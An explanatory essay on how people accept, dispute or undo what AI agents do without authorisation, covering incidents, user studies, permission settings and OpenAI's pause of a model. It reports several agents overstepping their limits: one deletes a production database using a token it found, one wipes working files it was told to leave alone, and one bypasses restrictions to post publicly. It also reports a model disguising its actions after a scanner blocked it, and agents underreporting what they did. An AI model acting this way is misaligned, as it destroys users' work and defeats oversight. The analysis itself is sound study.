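At PocketOS, the agent found that a password or key in the test environment didn't match. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. It used an access token found in an unrelated file, which PocketOS had created for managing web addresses but which also allowed deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that account is accurate, the agent was also wrong about what it was deleting. The production data would have survived if the guess had been correct, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

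The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to include the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume as the data. Crane restored the most recent backup he could recover, which was three months old, and spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers were arriving to pick up cars. Newer clients were missing from the restored database but were still paying through the payment service Stripe.

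More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, although it had separate disaster backups stored elsewhere. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact. An act can therefore look irreversible only because the person doesn't know that a copy exists. If Railway had found the copies sooner, Crane's customers would have been spared a day of emergency work. The delay probably also left Crane with two versions of the database to reconcile, because his customers had been using the old backup in the meantime.

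Craig's case began with a deletion he had effectively authorised. He had given 11 repair jobs to Claude Code, and the last involved clearing out and rebuilding a test copy of his software. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location. These led to his working files. According to Centrum.cz, the agent's script guarded against symbolic links, which are similar pointers, but not against junctions. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the test copy. GoEX can try out a file operation on a copy of the folder in an isolated environment, but even that might have missed the fault. It compares the copied folder's contents before and after the operation, and the damage was outside the folder that the agent was clearing.

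The agent noticed the damage and promptly told Craig to stop and read its message, but the script was deleting about 540 files a second and the warning came too late. The script had also deleted the part of Git's storage that holds file contents and history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a Git store on the same computer is not an independent backup. Commenters suggested recovery software, but DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how much Craig got back.

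Guillemot, who lost his home directory, had no daily backup either, but he recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other records. His case and Crane's suggest that recovery depends more on having copies that the agent's deletion doesn't affect than on reacting quickly. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few incidents that became news because the losses were large.

### How onlookers divided the blame

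Craig received little sympathy. His post drew more than 1,400 responses, and Reddit's automated summary called the incident "a major skill issue" because he had no remote backup. TechRadar quotes this summary as the consensus, though it may leave out a minority who disagreed. Readers of Tom's Hardware were similarly hard on Guillemot, and one called the missing backup "inexcusable".

The Daily Star reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after the agent's success with the test inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) saw nothing wrong with a little schadenfreude. But according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), many people were more worried than amused. If this could happen to a senior Meta director, they reasoned, less technical users would have little chance of intervening.

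Opinion was more divided over PocketOS, where a third party was also involved. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for deleting data without confirmation, keeping backups with the originals and issuing tokens with too much power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that Railway's process hadn't made it obvious which to choose. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticised the all-powerful tokens and PocketOS's decision to store one in its code. Commenters on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) asked why anyone would let an agent delete a volume or work near production data at all. In a FreeBSD forum thread with the same title as Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, some users also blamed the customer, but one argued that a hosting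 company should provide backups and shouldn't make deleting everything so easy. Another objected that a model that predicts text has nothing to confess.

These commenters chose to take part, and many are developers, so they don't represent users in general. They also tend to confuse the reason the agent deleted the files with the reason the loss is permanent, which is the missing backup. Craig had told the agent to leave his working files alone, and better backups would not have made it follow that instruction. Outcome bias may also add to the criticism, because few people would have commented on his backups if the eleventh job had gone as smoothly as the first ten.

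Zhang and colleagues observe that users often assume liability for an agent's errors, which leaves individuals with a risk that designers and providers helped to create. Providers can reduce that risk by delaying deletion, as Railway did. It already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted from its dashboard, but the direct route that the agent used erased them immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the delay to both routes, which also protects customers who give an agent more access than they realise.

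## What predicts acceptance, negotiation or reversal

Railway's 48-hour delay lets customers recover deleted data, but people who can undo an act may still keep it or ask for changes, because undoing it also has drawbacks.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an illustration, not a tested theory. It assumes that the person has noticed what the agent did and picks the option that seems most valuable:

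Keep: K

Negotiate: N − e − r + h · s

Reverse: W − u − d + s

K is the value of the result as it stands, N the value of a corrected result, and W the value of the result the person wanted. Negotiating takes effort (e) and carries a risk of making things worse (r). Reversing takes time to undo the act (u) and to redo the work (d). The last term, s, is the value of having made the decision oneself. Reversing restores all of s, while negotiating restores only a share, h, because the person chooses the changes but not the starting point.

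Suppose the developer of an online shop asks a coding agent how customers could download their past orders. The agent builds the feature instead of answering. The feature produces one file per order, but the developer wanted one per year. Unchanged, it will save the developer 60 minutes of answering customers' emails. A corrected version would save 70 minutes, and one built the developer's way would save 90.

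Asking for the correction takes 10 minutes, with a 10% chance of a fault that takes 50 minutes to fix, so the risk is 5 minutes. Undoing takes 5 minutes and redoing takes 40. The developer doesn't yet mind who made the decision, so s is 0, and h is 0.5. Each row below changes at most one of these numbers:

| Change to the starting numbers | Keep | Negotiate | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **60** | 55 | 45 |
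| Asking for the correction takes 2 minutes, not 10 | 60 | **63** | 45 |
| Redoing the work takes 20 minutes, not 40 | 60 | 55 | **65** |
| Having decided is worth 16 minutes, not 0 | 60 | **63** | 61 |
| Having decided is worth 30 minutes, not 0 | 60 | 70 | **75** |

How much a developer values having made the decision themselves can be enough to determine whether they accept, negotiate or reverse. A developer who values it at less than 10 minutes keeps the feature, one who values it at 10 to 20 minutes negotiates, and one who values it at more than 20 minutes reverses the agent's action. Two developers who agree about how good the feature is could therefore respond differently.

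An instant undo button would not change the first row, because reversing would still be worth only 50. Most of the effort is in redoing the work. The effort of undoing matters more when the developer finds out late and has built other things on top of the feature.

The model leaves out people's tendency to keep whatever is already in place, which would increase K. It also assumes that keeping the feature never restores the developer's sense of having decided. A developer who reviews and approves the feature may feel that the decision is now theirs, in which case s matters much less.

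### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that holds an agent's act constant, varies whether the agent asked first, and records whether people keep, dispute or undo the result. The German study of business-trip requests varied whether a chatbot asked for confirmation, but measured only people's ratings.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) held the quality of the act roughly constant. Thirty students and professionals read logs of an agent helping someone over a simulated week. In one log, the user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder for a language class. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds both without asking and tells the user afterwards, and nothing in the calendar conflicts. Across the logs, average trust on a five-point scale fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had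 respected the user's wishes stopped doing so. But participants were rating somebody else's agent, and their ratings don't show whether they would have kept the review session.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) records more of what people do, in an experiment where 37 people supervised an agent working in several office and messaging applications. Each person used both a chat window and a control panel with saved checkpoints and a rollback function. The agent's steps and errors came from recordings, so they were the same in both conditions. Eleven people rolled work back with the control panel, 17 times in total, and two did so with the chat window, four times in total.

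The paper gives no significance test for this difference. An exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of at most about 0.02, however many people used rollback in both conditions. The control panel also showed more information about the task, so the rollback function may not explain the whole difference. The experiment varied how people could respond but not whether the agent had asked before acting.

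In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people confirmed a simulated agent's work either at points along the way or only at the end, with the agent's speed and accuracy fixed. This resembles comparing an agent that asks first with one that acts first, but the agent's errors were ordinary mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, rather than unauthorised decisions.

The missing experiment would be harder to run than it sounds, because when an agent asks first, some people say no and the act never happens. Suppose 70 out of 100 people want a change. If the agent asks, those 70 get the change and keep it. If it acts first, all 100 get the change, and perhaps half of the 30 who didn't want it undo it. Comparing only people who received the change would show that 0% undid it when the agent asked and 15% when it acted first. Comparing how many people have the change at the end is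 more informative. That number is 70 if the agent asks and 85 if it acts first, and the difference is the 15 people who kept a change they would have refused.

### Grading the evidence

Stated preferences are the easiest evidence to collect, but they may not predict what people do. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do. Each person judged one imaginary task in each of nine areas of life. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence*, Jung, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people, 10 of them disabled, storyboards of AI tools that help teammates support each other.

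Two other studies asked people who already use agents about their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about when they step in and what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. These answers are closer to real behaviour, but people may remember being more careful than they were.

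Evidence is scarcest on what people do after an agent has finished, and it comes mainly from coding logs, the rollback experiment and developers' reports of what they accept.

In the table, "moderate" means observed behaviour supports the factor, though no study isolates its effect. "Weak" means the support comes mostly from ratings or self-reports. "Very weak" means the findings conflict or barely address the question. No factor is rated "strong", which would require experiments on completed acts that nobody had authorised.

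| Factor | Stated preference | Intervention during work | Behaviour after the act | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Clear | Little evidence | More rollbacks in one experiment | Moderate |
| Quality of the result | Clear | The main reasons developers report | Complaints in coding logs | Moderate |
| Breach of an explicit instruction | Clear | A common reason developers report | Complaints in coding logs | Moderate |
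| Disclosure by the agent | Clear | A few interview reports | No direct test | Weak |
| Visibility to others | Clear in small studies | No evidence | No evidence | Weak |
| Time pressure | Little evidence | Interview and survey reports | Developers' own reports | Weak |
| Whose interests are affected | Conflicting | No evidence | No evidence | Very weak |
| Expertise | Conflicting | Conflicting | No evidence | Very weak |

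### Reversibility and the quality of the result

People are more willing to let an agent act when they think they can limit the damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. One interviewee kept backups so that mistakes could be undone, but still preferred to do any deleting personally.

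Reversibility can therefore make people more likely to accept an act beforehand and, as the rollback experiment suggests, more likely to reverse it afterwards. It may also encourage them to keep an act for now, because they can change their minds later. A study that counted only immediate reversals would miss these later ones.

The effort of redoing work also seems to matter. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is the closest finding in either survey of practitioners to the choice in the model. But the statement combined a habit with a reason for it, so someone who has the habit for another reason might also have agreed.

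Developers step in mostly because the work is not what they wanted:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

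Developers could choose several reasons, and the percentages show how many reported each one, not how strongly they felt about it. The lower figure for risky commands therefore doesn't show that developers care less about them. Risky commands may be rarer. The software may also stop the agent before developers need to, since 63% of them required approval or warnings before risky actions.

Poor quality predicts that people will object, but not whether they will negotiate or reverse. Suppose the feature in the example has a fault and saves only 40 minutes as it stands. Negotiating is still worth 55 minutes, so it is now the best option. If the agent has also misunderstood the task, and even a corrected version would save only 50 minutes, negotiating is worth 35 minutes and reversing is better, at 45. People might therefore tend to correct poor execution but start again after a misunderstanding.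 Wu and colleagues did not ask what developers did after stepping in, so their survey can't test this.

### Broken instructions and disclosure

An agent can go beyond what a user wanted without exceeding its permissions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and sometimes found extra files and an edited README. In the survey, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

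In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted agents to check with them before departing from a plan, compared with 34% of other developers. People may want agents to ask at the points where agents have gone wrong before, although the survey can't show whether the preference or the intervention came first.

Oh and colleagues found the clearest sign that people care whether an agent follows instructions, not only how good its results are. In 88.3% of comparisons between agents whose work was equally good, participants preferred the one that respected the user's wishes about how far it could go on its own. One participant saw no major harm in what an agent had done but said "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

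However, the user in the language-class log had told the agent to ask every time, so the log can't show how people would react to an agent that acted without asking when it had never been told to ask. If trust fell just as far in a version without that instruction, people would be objecting to not being asked rather than to disobedience.

Refusing one action may also leave the agent free to do what the user wanted to prevent. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone in this position may want to reverse everything done since the first refusal, because they don't know which steps to dispute.

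Disclosure lets people decide how to respond, but it doesn't remove their objection. The language-class agent immediately and accurately reported what it had added, and trust still fell in logs of this kind. In the model, telling the developer about the feature changes none of the values, but it lets a developer who had unknowingly kept the feature choose whether to keep it. Disclosure should therefore lead to more approval, more reversal and less acquiescence.

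Agents often don't disclose enough for users to reverse an action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which a user's request could apply to more than one record. In one test condition, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The agents were more likely to act when the action could be undone, but they still disclosed little. Users who don't know that the request could have applied to another record can't use an undo function to correct the choice.

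People may not believe what an agent discloses. Of the 115 practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee stepped in when an agent claimed to have done something but didn't show the changes. A visible list of changes might therefore affect people's responses more than an admission in the chat, but researchers would have to compare the two.

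### Other people's time and opinions

The students who wanted to approve an email to their professor might suggest that people dislike delegating communication. But communication was among the tasks that Wheeler and colleagues' participants most wanted to hand over. These are the average preferences, from 0 for none of the task to 4 for all of it:

| Area | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
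| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace support | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People can want an agent to do most of a task and still want to approve the last step, which Wheeler and colleagues describe as a preference for bounded autonomy. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the answers they could classify explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a final say. But the question was about how the AI should do the task, so others may have wanted this without mentioning it.

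Whether a task affected the well-being of people participants cared about did not independently predict how much of it they would delegate. However, the analysis adjusted for trust in the agent, which may hide an effect. If people delegate less because they trust agents less with tasks that affect their families, adjusting for trust removes much of the difference. The question also did not cover agents that commit other people to doing something.

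Jung and colleagues tested reactions to that situation. In one storyboard, a team member called Riley has a chronic illness and ADHD and has saved a note that working alongside others helps her. When she mentions a deadline, the AI suggests to two teammates that they offer her a joint work session, without asking her first. The teammates agree, Riley accepts, and the AI schedules the session.

Participants were generally comfortable with the AI offering Riley a reminder, because the decision stayed with her. They were more hesitant about it contacting her teammates or arranging the session. One participant would accept an AI's request to turn on captions, but not "something which requires me to block time on my own calendar". Another wanted the person who needs help to stay in control, and didn't want the AI to assume it should schedule something. They did not regard a saved preference as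 consent on each occasion.

An act can affect other people's interests, embarrass the user, or do both. Booking a session takes up the teammates' time, and contacting them may also draw attention to Riley's difficulties. A participant with ADD had avoided asking her manager for support because she feared it would come up in a performance review. Someone with that concern could cancel a session, but colleagues would still know why the AI had suggested it.

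Visibility may therefore make people more alarmed but less likely to reverse an act. Cancelling a meeting means explaining to colleagues that an AI arranged it, and some people may attend to avoid that conversation. This is a guess, because none of these studies recorded what people did after an agent had committed someone else's time.

### Time pressure and expertise

A deadline makes each minute spent correcting or redoing work matter more. In the example, suppose the developer values having made the decision at 30 minutes and would normally reverse. If each minute spent before the deadline counts double, negotiating is worth 55, reversing is worth 30, and keeping the feature is still worth 60, so the developer keeps it.

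People who use agents also seem to review work less carefully under pressure. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything", and described testing the result and shipping it if it worked. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was small (about 0.21), and the survey can't establish causation.

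The timing of help also affects whether people accept it. Oh and colleagues found that participants would accept correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with their current work, but in 97.8% of cases when it was prepared while they were away, even if they had to correct it the next morning. These offers were imagined, but an agent that acts while its user is busy may likewise meet more resistance than one that does the same work overnight.

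Expertise could make reversal more likely, because an expert can spot a poor result and redo it quickly, or less likely, because an expert can also see more easily that a result is good. Familiarity with agents is a separate factor. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted to delegate more of a task if they had already used AI for it, but how much they said they knew about AI made no detectable difference. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

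People who know about the risks don't necessarily check more. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not significantly less likely than others to approve its actions without close review.

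Some of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2.1%. All the activities were part of software development, so the type of activity might matter more across a wider range of tasks. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and a developer who gives an agent a lot of autonomy may still be quick to undo what it does.

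## How people change their way of working afterwards

The amount of autonomy people give an agent can also change over time. Someone whose agent has acted without permission often has more work for it the next day, and has to decide whether to carry on as before. There are four main courses. Take the website owner whose agent removed four fields from the sign-up form:

| Course | What the owner does | What happens when the agent next tries to remove a field |
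|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Blocks deletions, or moves the agent to a test copy of the site | The agent has to ask, or changes only the copy |
| Watching and interrupting | Lets the agent edit freely but follows the list of changes | The owner sees the edit and can step in |
| Loosening | Allows all edits and stops checking them | The field disappears, perhaps unnoticed |
| Giving up the tool | Edits the form by hand | There is no agent to remove it |

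A person can respond in more than one of these ways. The owner might block deletions on the live site, stop checking what the agent does in the test copy, and never again let it write to customers.

### Tightening

People can tighten their control with narrower permissions, test environments, backups and written rules. Written rules are the weakest of these, since the model can forget them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to remember instructions helped.

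Software can enforce a rule even if the user later wants to break it. Anthropic lets organisations list actions that the automated check in its auto mode must never approve, even at a user's request. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do out of habit than clicking "allow".

People don't always keep tight settings. According to Anthropic, permission prompts were wearing out engineers at the payroll company Gusto and pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely, so Gusto adopted auto mode. Published usage data don't seem to show how many people tighten their settings after an incident, or how long they keep them that way.

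### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

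Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because approving each action and interrupting the agent are alternative ways to supervise it. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

The move to auto-approval is probably not the whole explanation, though. Suppose that users interrupt a fixed share of turns in auto-approved sessions and a lower fixed share in other sessions, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The overall rate would then rise from 5% to 9% only if the two shares were 21% and 1%:

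New users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

Experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

Such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more under the same settings. Anthropic suggests these users may have a better sense of when to step in, or attempt harder tasks that need more input.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

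Many interruptions also have little to do with an agent exceeding its authority. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. A rising interruption rate therefore doesn't mean users are catching more unauthorised acts.

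Watching an agent works only if the person is there. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Interrupting also can't stop an action that finishes at once, such as sending an email. In separate data on agents that customers had built with its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. It may make sense to require approval for those and watch the rest.

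The shift may also be slower outside programming. Developers can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking legal or medical work can take as much expertise as doing it.

### Did individual users change?

The Claude Code figures compare users at different levels of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day.

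Suppose that 100 people start using the agent. Sixty are cautious and never use auto-approval, while 40 are confident and use it in half their sessions. Most of the cautious users then leave or use the agent only occasionally:

| | At the start | At 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 60 | 10 |
| Confident users | 40 | 40 |
| Sessions with auto-approval | 20% | 40% |

Auto-approval doubles in the example, as it did in the real data, although nobody has changed their habits. If confident users also interrupt more, the departures that doubled auto-approval would raise the interruption rate too.

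People may also change their settings even though their preferences have stayed the same. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so a user who had wanted more autonomy from the beginning would count as a manual approver until they found the setting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record when they changed a setting and what happened just before.

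Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This does not necessarily contradict the rise in interruptions, because it compares months instead of levels of experience and counts interventions per session instead of interruptions per turn. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved.

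### Loosening by rule and by default

People often loosen their supervision of an agent through small decisions that seem reasonable at the time. For example, a user who has approved the same harmless command 30 times might click "don't ask again", and later write a rule that covers similar commands. The user can do all this without deciding to stop supervising the agent.

About half of active command-line users had written allow rules by hand, and these rules can be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programming languages such as Python, which permit nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost every handwritten rule set was broad; otherwise, about 24% of active users had such broad rules. Anthropic also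 reported growth of about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20% and 40%, because the two reports may count different settings and cover different users.

When many people moved to auto mode in August 2026, those who had been approving each action had less say over what the agent did, while those who had been bypassing permissions gained a check on commands that had run freely. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code until the user switches to another mode.

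People with the loosest settings may be the least affected. Someone who had already chosen a different default might see one prompt suggesting auto mode, and a pinned default did not change. A user who had deliberately made bypass mode the default could therefore continue without the check.

Auto mode remained optional for large organisations at first so that administrators could review it. Some adopted it for everyone, including the healthcare company Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 employees. In October, Anthropic announced the extension of auto mode to most Claude apps and said it would email administrators of large organisations before changing their default. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

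People tend to keep defaults, so high use of auto mode after August will be weak evidence of how much autonomy they want agents to have. They also have practical reasons to keep using it. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in organisations complete about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive developers may have adopted it first.

### Authorised but still unwanted

As people give agents broader permissions, fewer of the agents' acts need approval, so fewer count as unauthorised, though they may be just as unwelcome. Suppose an agent makes ten edits in March that its user would have refused, four of which required approval under the user's settings. In April, the user allows all edits. If the agent makes the same ten edits again, the number of unauthorised edits falls from four to zero, but all ten are still unwanted.

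In one of Anthropic's internal incidents with auto mode, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check blocked the attempt. If the check had allowed it, Claude would have had formal permission to proceed but would have created far more access than the person had asked for.

An explicit instruction still overrides the settings, so the difficult cases are those where the person gave no instruction because they didn't expect the agent to do what it did. Someone who deliberately allowed all edits knowingly took that risk, unlike someone who never noticed a new default.

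Researchers need to ask separately whether the agent had permission and whether the person would have refused. Otherwise, a company could report almost no unauthorised acts just by changing a setting.

### Giving up the tool

The Claude Code study can't show why people stop using an agent, because those who stop no longer appear in the data. The closest experiments are on algorithm aversion, a tendency to choose a less accurate human over an algorithm.

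In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Each person first saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students, how accurate their own predictions were, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

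People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen nothing. People who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, which was not significantly lower than the 2.70 among those who had seen nothing.

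Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in three other studies that varied what people saw. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

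But the effect was only partial. The largest study had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% if they had. The researchers designed this study as a direct repeat of an earlier one because they had seen weaker results in some similar studies.

Later research suggests that aversion to AI in general is modest and depends on the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 163-study review intended to reconcile algorithm aversion with a 2019 finding that people preferred advice from AI. According to the review, people's responses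 depend on how capable they think the AI is and how much they think a decision requires personal treatment. Both reviews cover attitudes to AI more broadly, so they don't directly test whether people abandon it after seeing a mistake.

### A little control restores use

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, had people predict how high-school students ranked on a maths test. They told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first two studies, people chose between the model and their own predictions:

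| What people could do if they chose the model | First study (288 people) | Second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% chose it | 47% chose it |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 predictions | 73% | – |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

The amount of control made little difference as long as people had some. People who could adjust predictions by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.33 on average.

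In the third study, people used the model for ten predictions, learned how far off the results were, and then chose a method for another ten. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's predictions, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Having some control early on may therefore make people more willing to give up that control later.

People are more willing to use predictions they can adjust, whether those come from an algorithm or another person. In a further experiment, allowing small adjustments raised the share who chose a statistical model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

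### Unwanted acts that were not mistakes

These experiments measured errors against a correct answer. An agent can act without authorisation and make no such error, for example by sending an excellent email before it is approved, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply.

The 2015 result depended largely on lost confidence in the model's predictions. If an agent sends a good email without asking, its user has reason to doubt that it will wait next time, but not that it writes well. People might respond to a mistake by checking the agent's work more carefully or no longer using it for that task, but after a good but unauthorised act, it would make more sense to let the agent do the same work with fewer permissions. Trust can fall without a mistake, as it did with the agent that added a review session to its user's calendar.

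The choices also differ, because the 2015 participants had to use either the model or a human for all their paid predictions, while an agent's user can usually change its settings and keep using it. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of results from over 119,000 people, treats accepting AI as a tool and accepting it as an agent as two perspectives. A forecasting model is a tool because it changes nothing until someone uses its prediction.

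The research on control seems more relevant. Adjusting a prediction before it counts is similar to editing an email before the agent sends it, and a preview might keep people using an agent they would otherwise give up. But the finding is worrying because, judging by their choices, people in the second study were nearly as satisfied with a tiny amount of control as with five times as much. A preview of the wording could make someone comfortable with an agent that still chooses the recipients. Yan's participants felt in control while approving a lot of overreach.

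Researchers could test whether algorithm aversion applies by varying whether an agent's work is good and whether it waited for permission, then recording what people let it do over the following month. If only bad work made people stop using the agent, and only unauthorised acts made them choose stricter settings, the two reactions would be distinct.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

An organisation can take several of these courses in turn. In July 2026, OpenAI described its staff's trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During a test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around restrictions meant to keep it off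 outside systems, and posted its results publicly.

The model had found a way to train a small language model in significantly fewer steps. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised what it was doing after a security scanner blocked its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a person or an automated check approving actions one at a time could miss what they amounted to together.

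OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by re-running a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often.

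This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include how many people used the model or how often the monitor stopped it. Most users couldn't copy the whole response because they can't retrain a model or build a monitor. They can still pause an agent, turn the incident into a test, and restore the agent's permissions only after it passes.

After the July safeguards, OpenAI still saw a need to strengthen monitoring and containment further. Its later post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, explains that this had become more urgent because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in an upcoming model.
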